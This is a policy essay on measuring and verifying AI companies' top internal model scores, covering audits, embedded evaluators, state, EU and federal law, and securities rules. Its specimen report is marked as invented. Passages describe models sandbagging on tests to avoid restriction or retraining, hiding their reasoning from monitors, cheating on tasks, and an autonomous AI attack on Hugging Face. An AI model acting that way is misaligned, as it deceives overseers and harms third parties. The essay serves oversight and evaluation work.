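A company can also measure how much of its own research AI does. OpenAI publishes the share of research tasks that coding agents completed without human help, grouped by how long each task would probably have taken a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November results.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
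|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the rise does not measure improvement in capability alone. Suppose an agent completes 70% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, its success rate is 45%. If they come to trust the agent and make three-quarters of the tasks difficult, the rate falls to 32.5%, even though the agent has not changed. Such a measure also need not saturate, because researchers can keep assigning harder work.

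The reported figures also depend on the method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. A company that counted those as completed unaided would have reported a much higher number. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures do not form a single series.

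Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates from benchmark scores that on 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the length he calculates from OpenAI's internal data, which implies a length of about 12 minutes. His ratio for Google's data implies about 9 minutes.

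A gap this large probably reflects a real difference between tidy benchmark tasks and ordinary research, but the 80% threshold also exaggerates the gap. If more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible or too vague to complete, no model can reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection himself. A report would be more informative if it gave success rates for several task lengths, as OpenAI does, instead of only the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

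Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of 14 measures.

| Source of the data | What the company would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tests; AI, human and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often controls catch an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; the fall in computing needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff's use of AI and the productivity gains they report; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
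| Work records | How researchers spend their time; defects in work done by AI; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Company records | The number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing among activities; computing's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without human approval |

Chan and colleagues don't expect any one measure to be enough. For example, computing's share of research spending will rise if AI replaces researchers, but also if the company keeps all its staff and buys more chips. A reader would need the number of researchers to tell the two apart. Some measures are more sensitive than benchmark scores, so they suggest that governments collect four of them confidentially, perhaps as industry totals: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, how computing is divided, and computing's share of research spending.

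OpenAI's November report covers several of these subjects, including researchers' time, their opinions, and the cost of agents compared with human labor. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the coding agents. These figures describe ordinary use by many researchers, so they can supplement top internal scores but not replace them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also renewed its proposal that companies publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development, but gave no date for its next update.

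### A specimen report

The following report is for Example AI, an invented company, on 1 January. **All of its numbers are invented.** Scores are pass@1 unless the table gives another measure. Figures after "±" are 95% ranges that reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

| | Cybersecurity | Software engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200, private | 100, public | 40, private |
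| Internal model | N1, no safeguards | N1 | N1-R, tuned for research |
| First use by staff | 20 November | 20 November | 5 December |
| Date of test | 28 December | 27 December | 29 December |
| Harness | Shared public harness | Company's coding tool | Company's research tool |
| Attempts per task | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Budget per attempt | $50 | $50 | $200 |
| **Top internal score** | **62% ± 6** | **91% ± 5** | **48% ± 13** |
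| Best public model, same conditions | 41% ± 6 | 88% ± 5 | 39% ± 13 |
| Gap in points | 21 ± 6 | 3 ± 4 | 9 ± 11 |
| Public model as customers get it | 6% | 88% | 39% |
| Pass@5 for the internal model | 79% | 93% | 66% |
| Highest score at any budget | 74% at $500 | 92% at $500 | 55% at $2,000 |
| Top internal score three months ago | 44% | 87% | 45% |
| Known problems | None | 6 tasks that no model can pass | None |

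The 21-point cybersecurity gap is well outside its error range. The public model's 41% is close to the 44% the internal model scored three months ago, so the public is roughly three months behind in this area. Staff with access to the unrestricted model can get 62%, while customers get 6%. The better model accounts for 21 points of that 56-point difference, and the safeguards account for the other 35. A thief who stole N1 without safeguards could retry failed attacks or spend more on each one, so the 79% and 74% figures matter too.

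Six tasks in the software test are impossible, so the maximum score is 94%. Both models are close to that maximum, so the small gap between them in the software column doesn't show that the internal model is barely better than the public one. The company needs a harder test, and should run it on both models before dropping the current one.

The research gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 20 points. This range is narrower than the two scores' separate ranges would suggest, because both models attempted the same tasks and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The 48% is also N1-R's score, so a reader can't assume that N1 would do as well.

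Example AI also reports that its agents completed 52% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 45% three months earlier. The figure would have been 48% if the mix of tasks had not changed. So only three points of the seven-point rise come from higher success rates on the same kinds of task, and the other four from researchers assigning easier ones.

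## Who could check the reported scores

A reader of Example AI's report would have to take its 62% on trust. Before accepting that number as the company's top internal score in cybersecurity, an auditor would need to establish that:

- the model solved 62% of the tasks under the stated conditions
- the company's staff were not using a stronger model
- the company tried as hard as the rules require
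- no other run, on this model or any other, did better

Rerunning a benchmark only shows whether the reported score is correct. Suppose a company reports 61%, and an auditor given the same model, harness and tasks also measures 61%. The company reported that run honestly, but the auditor would get the same result even if the company also had a stronger model, a better harness that its engineers use every day, or an unreported run that reached 75%. A much higher score from the auditor would be good evidence that the company hadn't tried hard enough, but the lack of one proves little, because an outsider with a few days' access will rarely get more out of a model than the people who built it.

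Internal models are also harder to retest, since the company has to supply them. An auditor who reaches a model through an API can't see which model is answering. The hash in annawang's proposal would help, but someone would have to recompute it from the weights running on the company's servers.

### Accurate scores that mislead

A company can follow every rule and still report a score that is too low, because the model may deliberately underperform to hide its capabilities. Delaney and colleagues call this sandbagging. A model might do it if it can recognize a test and its training has led it to prefer a low score, perhaps because a high score in hacking would bring restrictions or retraining. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested as one reason outsiders need access to more than the finished model.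 The company could also cause low scores itself by training the model to fail at certain tasks.

Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. It also found many cases of cheating. METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" as well, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Both checks depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Reading the reasoning also works less well on models that can hide it, and employees told Axios that some newer models do.

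A model's pattern of failures can also be suspicious, for example if it solves 60% of the hard tasks but only 50% of the easy ones, though a faulty harness could have the same effect. Testers can also train the model briefly on a few dozen worked solutions. That is too little to teach it much about hacking, so a large jump in its score would suggest that it already had the ability.

Training to the test makes a score misleadingly high. A result on 200 hacking tasks is interesting because those tasks represent thousands of others. If engineers train the model on the 200, or on large numbers of close imitations, the score can rise while the model hardly improves at anything else. This can happen without cheating, because a team under pressure to raise a published score will naturally collect training tasks that resemble the benchmark. A reporting rule that names its benchmarks in advance gives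 every company a target to train toward. Cotra has the same worry about tests of models' behavior, where outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the model or taught it to game the benchmark.

An auditor can best check a score by testing the model on new tasks. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 published tasks and 60% on 100 new ones of the same kind. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be luck. The new tasks might be harder, so the auditor should also test a model whose developer had no reason to train for the benchmark. If that model scores 62% on the published tasks and 60% on the new ones, the two sets are about equally hard, and most of the first model's 20-point drop probably comes from training for the benchmark.

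Companies want high coding scores but may fear high hacking scores, so an auditor should look harder for training to the test in coding and for underperformance in hacking.

### What each kind of checker can see

| Means of checking | What the checker sees | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reruns | Public models | The tester and its funders | The tester |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Varies; some take no fee | The evaluator, subject to the company's redactions |
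| Government testing | Whatever the company supplies or the law requires | Taxpayers | The government |
| Audits of records | Logs of training and test runs | Usually the company | Depends on the contract |
| Whistleblowers | What one employee has seen | Nobody; the employee bears the risk | The employee, then a journalist or regulator |

Reruns by outside groups are the most independent check, since Epoch AI or Vals AI can publish a result without anyone's permission. One proposal would extend these reruns to every benchmark score in a launch announcement. At least a week before the launch, the company would choose the benchmarks and give an auditor access to the model. The auditor would run the benchmarks by a standard method, and also with the company's own tools if the company wished, then publish the results on launch day. The auditors would be nonprofits funded by companies, governments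 and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and companies would hold no seats on their boards.

The model for checking reported scores is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Participation is voluntary, but good ratings help carmakers sell cars. Governments and other large buyers of AI could add pressure by refusing to sign big contracts for models that no auditor had tested.

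Such a scheme would end the confusion over which companies ran 477, 489 or 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. It would do less to stop companies from omitting scores, because a company could run every benchmark privately and then ask the auditor to run only the ones it did well on. The auditor should therefore choose the benchmarks. A bigger limitation is that the scheme applies only to launches, so an auditor would never see an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2. Unlike a crash tester, who can buy a car from a dealer, the auditor could not buy an internal model, because nobody sells them.

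Government testers could use classified knowledge of real targets to judge what a hacking score means, and could test every company's models under the same conditions. But a government can restrict the product it is testing, as the US government did with Fable 5 in June. That may make companies want to show officials no more than they must. Officials can also keep the results secret, in which case the public is no better informed.

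An auditor is most likely to find an omitted result in the company's records, since its systems log the computing used by every test. But sampling those records is a poor way to check that the reported score is the highest. Suppose a company ran a benchmark 1,000 times in a quarter and one run beat the reported score. An auditor who read 100 runs at random would have a 10% chance of finding it, so the auditor needs the whole database, sorted by score.

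The next step is to make sure the database is complete. An auditor could pick test jobs at random from a separate record, such as the log that assigns chips to jobs, and look each one up. If the company had kept 5% of its test runs out of the database, the chance that 60 random jobs would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

This works well against routine concealment. If the company had hidden just one run in 1,000, the chance would be only 6%.

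Employees are the main protection against a single hidden run. If 20 people know about it, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If AI agents run the tests and only three people see the results, the chance falls to 14%. Whistleblowers see only part of the company's work and may misjudge it, so their reports are most useful to someone who can check the records.

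### What METR found in Anthropic's documents

Outsiders can find flaws in a company's evidence by reading it, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. METR (2026) examined the part of the February report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR found that one missing answer had been counted as a negative answer. METR also thought the survey had too few participants and too coarse a set of answers to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to fully automate it.

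METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. METR published this review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the first version of the company's report got wrong.

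Compared with the private version, the public version of the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though its wording was not clearly false. METR could report this because it had read both versions and because Anthropic let it publish some of the private figures, which Anthropic could have redacted.

Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, five days after METR's review, when it said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models, so it did not concede METR's point about the mid-July models.

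Nobody could have found either problem by rerunning a benchmark. METR needed the survey answers and the private report, which only Anthropic could provide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model come too late. It cites the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

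METR had tried a lighter arrangement earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The companies approved what METR disclosed, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. Unannounced withdrawal protects a company from embarrassment, but it also brings back the problem in Dye's model, because outsiders can't tell a company that is hiding something from one that never took part. Which model counts as "most capable" also depends on the date, since the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March and Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February.

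Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

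OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organizations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the organizations' reports and ask to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks of Anthropic's models | Its assessments, with some redactions |
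| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), with a test of its monitoring planned | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
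| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's four assessors examine how models behave and whether OpenAI would catch bad behavior. None of them has the job of confirming a top internal score.

Transluce's terms would rule out such a check anyway. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, but may not publish any results on internal-only models. They can publish what access they asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

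Apollo Research has more freedom to report what it finds. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

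That last rule would matter a good deal in an audit of scores. If an engineer mentioned an unreported run that reached 75%, the auditor couldn't publish this on the engineer's word, but could look for the run in the records or report that the company had refused to confirm something. The engineer would also be taking a risk. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Someone who wanted to report a hidden result in confidence would therefore do better to go elsewhere.

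Critics told NPR that these terms fall far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI agreed to the assessments voluntarily and thinks it chose credible partners, but concludes that it has not met Altman's pledge.

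Payment can compromise an evaluator as much as the terms of access can. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic, however, is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. A damaging report could therefore hurt the wider business relationship as well as the evaluation contract. Anthropic agrees that the money for evaluation should come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet.

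### Whether access is enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes between access and evidence, which companies' announcements tend to blur, and discusses how to make the results of outside access useful. Giving six people employee badges does not in itself produce a finding. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. (Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.) For a top internal score, useful evidence would include the task-by-task results and the log of other runs, so that a second auditor could repeat the check and reach the same answer.

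Cotra goes further and wants that kind of evidence made public. She thinks it is too early to audit companies' safety claims, so she wants outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, gathering evidence, and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard questions.

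She expects several benefits. Companies would learn how their rivals handle safety, which they can't easily discuss in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than employees do, could join the debate. The public could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, the public can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one, and a company can pick the most lenient evaluator.

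Anthropic responds that it can't share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It would rather show this material to evaluators and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The results so far are mixed. In the October assessment, METR could state its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them, so readers got roughly the kind of verdict Cotra warns about, though she accepts that full openness is unrealistic. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it published an appendix on its methods but kept its prompts and code private.

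As a compromise, a company could publish a list of every run of the benchmark that quarter, giving the date and score but replacing model names with codes. Readers could see whether the reported score was the highest on the list, and an evaluator with access to the computing logs could check that the list was complete. Companies would probably resist even this, because rivals would learn how many models a company was testing and how quickly its scores were rising.

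## What laws and company policies already require

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires companies to publish their top internal scores. California comes closest by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois will add similar duties in January 2027. Federal arrangements are voluntary and partly secret. Securities law penalizes misleading statements much more readily than failure to disclose.

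### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes computing used for later fine-tuning, and a model counts whether or not the company releases it. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

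The law ties public reporting to release. A large developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model" that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of those assessments". A system card is enough. To deploy means "to make a frontier model available to a third party", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving METR access therefore does not count as deployment, and a model that only staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, does not require a report. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview on 7 April, since its partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software. It is less clear whether giving a few customers access in March counted as deployment, because Anthropic described that as testing.

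The confidential part does cover internal models. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its models, "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it specifies. The word "any" is open to interpretation, because a company that made one assessment a year might have nothing to summarize in the other three quarters. The company's safety framework is supposed to prevent this. The framework must set out how the company assesses and limits risks before it uses a model extensively internally (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the company writes the framework itself.

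Even a diligent summary might contain no scores. The law names no benchmark, and the result of an assessment could be a verdict such as "below our threshold". A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
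- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

A model that makes human hackers ten times as productive doesn't clearly fit any of these. Nor does one that doubles the speed of AI research, unless the company links that to a loss of control.

The public can't request the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's Public Records Act. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with "a specific need to know" may read them. The law permits officials to pass reports of safety incidents to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. It doesn't give the same permission for the internal-use summaries, and it is unclear whether the office could share them anyway. The office's first annual report, due on 1 January 2027, is only required to cover incidents.

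An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The legislature nevertheless kept a finding that public trust "would significantly benefit" from information about frontier AI capabilities.

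SB 53 forbids a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A fabricated score on a hacking test could break this rule if it made a dangerous model look safe, but the fabrication could be hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

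The whistleblower protections are also narrow, covering only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when the information points to a serious danger or a violation of the law. They would probably not protect an engineer who reported that the company had left out its best coding score, because leaving it out is legal. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

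*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. The law probably did not apply because most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls.

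*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing what they know and public bodies checking it. It lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If the state required companies to name their benchmarks, SB 53 would come much closer to requiring them to report scores, though scores for internal models would go only to the state.

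### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws have the same computing and revenue thresholds and mostly the same wording. Like California's law, the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a confidential summary of internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Unlike in California, a new office within the state's financial regulator must agree to any other schedule. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies.

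The office can also make new rules. If it decides that they would serve the law's purpose, it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". This is the most promising basis in the three state laws for a rule on public scores, because New York might not need a new statute. But a company could reasonably object that the same law keeps internal-use assessments out of public records, which suggests that lawmakers wanted such information to stay confidential. The lawmakers' examples of additional requirements are also modest, such as sending the office a copy of the safety framework.

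RAISE applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". It may not cover an internal model that runs in a Texas data center for engineers in San Francisco. If staff in a New York office also use the model, it is probably operating partly in the state, but the law doesn't define "operating".

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It uses the same thresholds as California's law and likewise requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of internal-use assessments. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

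Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section" and receives all materials reasonably necessary to do so. The section does not require companies to report their top internal scores, so a company could pass the audit without having reported any. But it also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checked thoroughly for violations of that ban would have to compare the company's published results with its test records, and might find a much higher score that the company had left out. It is unknown whether auditors will interpret their job this broadly.

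The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also make the risk summaries in its release reports machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", which would make any scores in them easier to compare.

The auditor may charge a fee, but neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party". The wording leaves it unclear whether a firm like Accenture, which is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and a major customer, could do the audit.

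In New York and Illinois, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires test results more directly, but it is less clear about internal models. It applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation that describes its "evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The results can include benchmark scores. The public has no right to see the documentation, and no rule requires it to include the best result from an unreleased model.

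Delaney and colleagues note that the Act does not specify whether its duties on systemic risk apply to internal use. One of its recitals exempts a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves. A model that writes training data for next year's product might count as essential to that product, but no court has settled the question.

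The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, helps a little. Its definition of use includes use by the company itself, and signatories must consider a model's "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of risk. They must also send the AI Office a report on each covered model. According to Delaney and colleagues, this report must describe how the model has been used, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models.

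That report is due when the model goes on the market. For a company's most capable models on the market, the Code then generally requires an update at least every six months. The public gets at most a high-level summary of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code binds only its signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it must show its compliance with the Act another way.

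### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order on early access to AI models on 2 June 2026. It "encourages—but does not require" companies to take part (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order requires federal agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for companies to work with the government. The testing process will also set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

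Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August as the deadline for the executive order's framework. Under the framework, a company may ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and may let the government use a covered model before others do. The assessments can be shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require that they be made public.

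Reports of the executive order differ on when the government's period of access ends. *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes access up to 30 days before a broader release. The clause quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) counts the 30 days back from release "to other trusted partners". If the order had existed in the spring and Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days with Mythos Preview, access would have begun on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model. The 30 days would never begin for a model that the company does not plan to share.

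The tests are classified, so outsiders can't see which benchmarks the government uses or what score makes a model "covered". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials were also withholding information about the framework itself. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the government had other means of pressure in June, when it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies may therefore feel they have to comply with voluntary requests.

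The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines under the accord (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

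None of these deadlines is for publishing scores. The auditors could still help with that, because confirming a company's top internal score requires reading its test records. But until the standards exist, nobody can tell whether the auditors will read those records or only check that the company has the right committees.

Congress could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan draft bill would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet. How much of SB 53 the bill would displace depends on whether a duty to report on a model counts as regulating its development.

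### What securities law adds

Anthropic's move to the stock market subjects it to laws written to protect investors. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements about material facts. It also bars a company from omitting a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading.

The Supreme Court considered the scope of this second part in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the use of that oil. The company did not discuss the rule in its filings. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%. Investors sued, arguing that a separate regulation had required the company to disclose known trends that could affect its business.

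The court unanimously held that investors can't sue under that part of Rule 10b-5 over a "pure omission", even if another regulation required the disclosure. They can sue over a half-truth. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

If an AI company's internal model scores 90% on a benchmark where its best public model scores 70%, the company's legal position depends on what it has told investors.

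| What the company tells investors | Likely position under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the benchmark | A pure omission, so no claim under this part of the rule |
| "Our public model scores 70%" | True, and probably not misleading on its own |
| "Our models are improving gradually" | Possibly a half-truth if the jump to 90% is material |
| "Our most capable model scores 70%" | False |

The third row is the hard one, and the court declined to decide when a statement becomes a half-truth. It also left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 could cover pure omissions. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to say as little as possible about its internal models. Anthropic has already told investors, in its amended filing of 10 November, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so it must now make sure that the filing doesn't mislead them about that progress.

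A company can face legal action for staying silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce the duty to disclose known trends, which private investors could not do in *Macquarie*. People who buy newly issued shares can also sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling them, leaves out a material fact that the rules required. A company that expected a new hacking capability to bring export controls might have to describe that risk, but it could probably do so in a paragraph, without giving any benchmark scores.

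#### Could a score be material?

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts should weigh both an uncertain event's probability and the size of its potential effect. No court appears to have applied this test to a benchmark result.

In an invented example, a coding score suggests a 30% chance of a new product that would add 10% to the company's value, an expected gain of 3%. A hacking score suggests a 25% chance of restrictions that would cut the company's value by 40%, an expected loss of 10%. The hacking score is more likely to be material, though the courts have no fixed percentage above which a fact is material. Such restrictions are plausible, since customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June.

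Most scores would probably not qualify as material. Investors can learn almost nothing about profits from a two-point gain on a benchmark few of them have heard of. But a company can't dismiss a result only because the gain is within the margin of error. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat reports of a drug's side effects as immaterial merely because they weren't statistically significant.

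#### Telling some investors first

Regulation FD, in force since 2000, bars a public company from giving material information to favored investors before everyone else. If its executives tell a fund manager or a stock analyst, they must tell the public at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was a mistake. The rule doesn't apply to a recipient who has agreed to keep the information confidential, so Anthropic can show its scores to METR under a confidentiality agreement. It can also generally report them to a regulator. It needs more care with Google and Amazon, which have tested or used its models and own part of the company.

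Regulation FD controls who hears first, but it does not require a company to tell anyone. It may even encourage secrecy, since an executive who can't mention a score privately can easily choose not to mention it at all. Employees who know of a material score can't legally trade on it until the company makes it public.

### What companies promise

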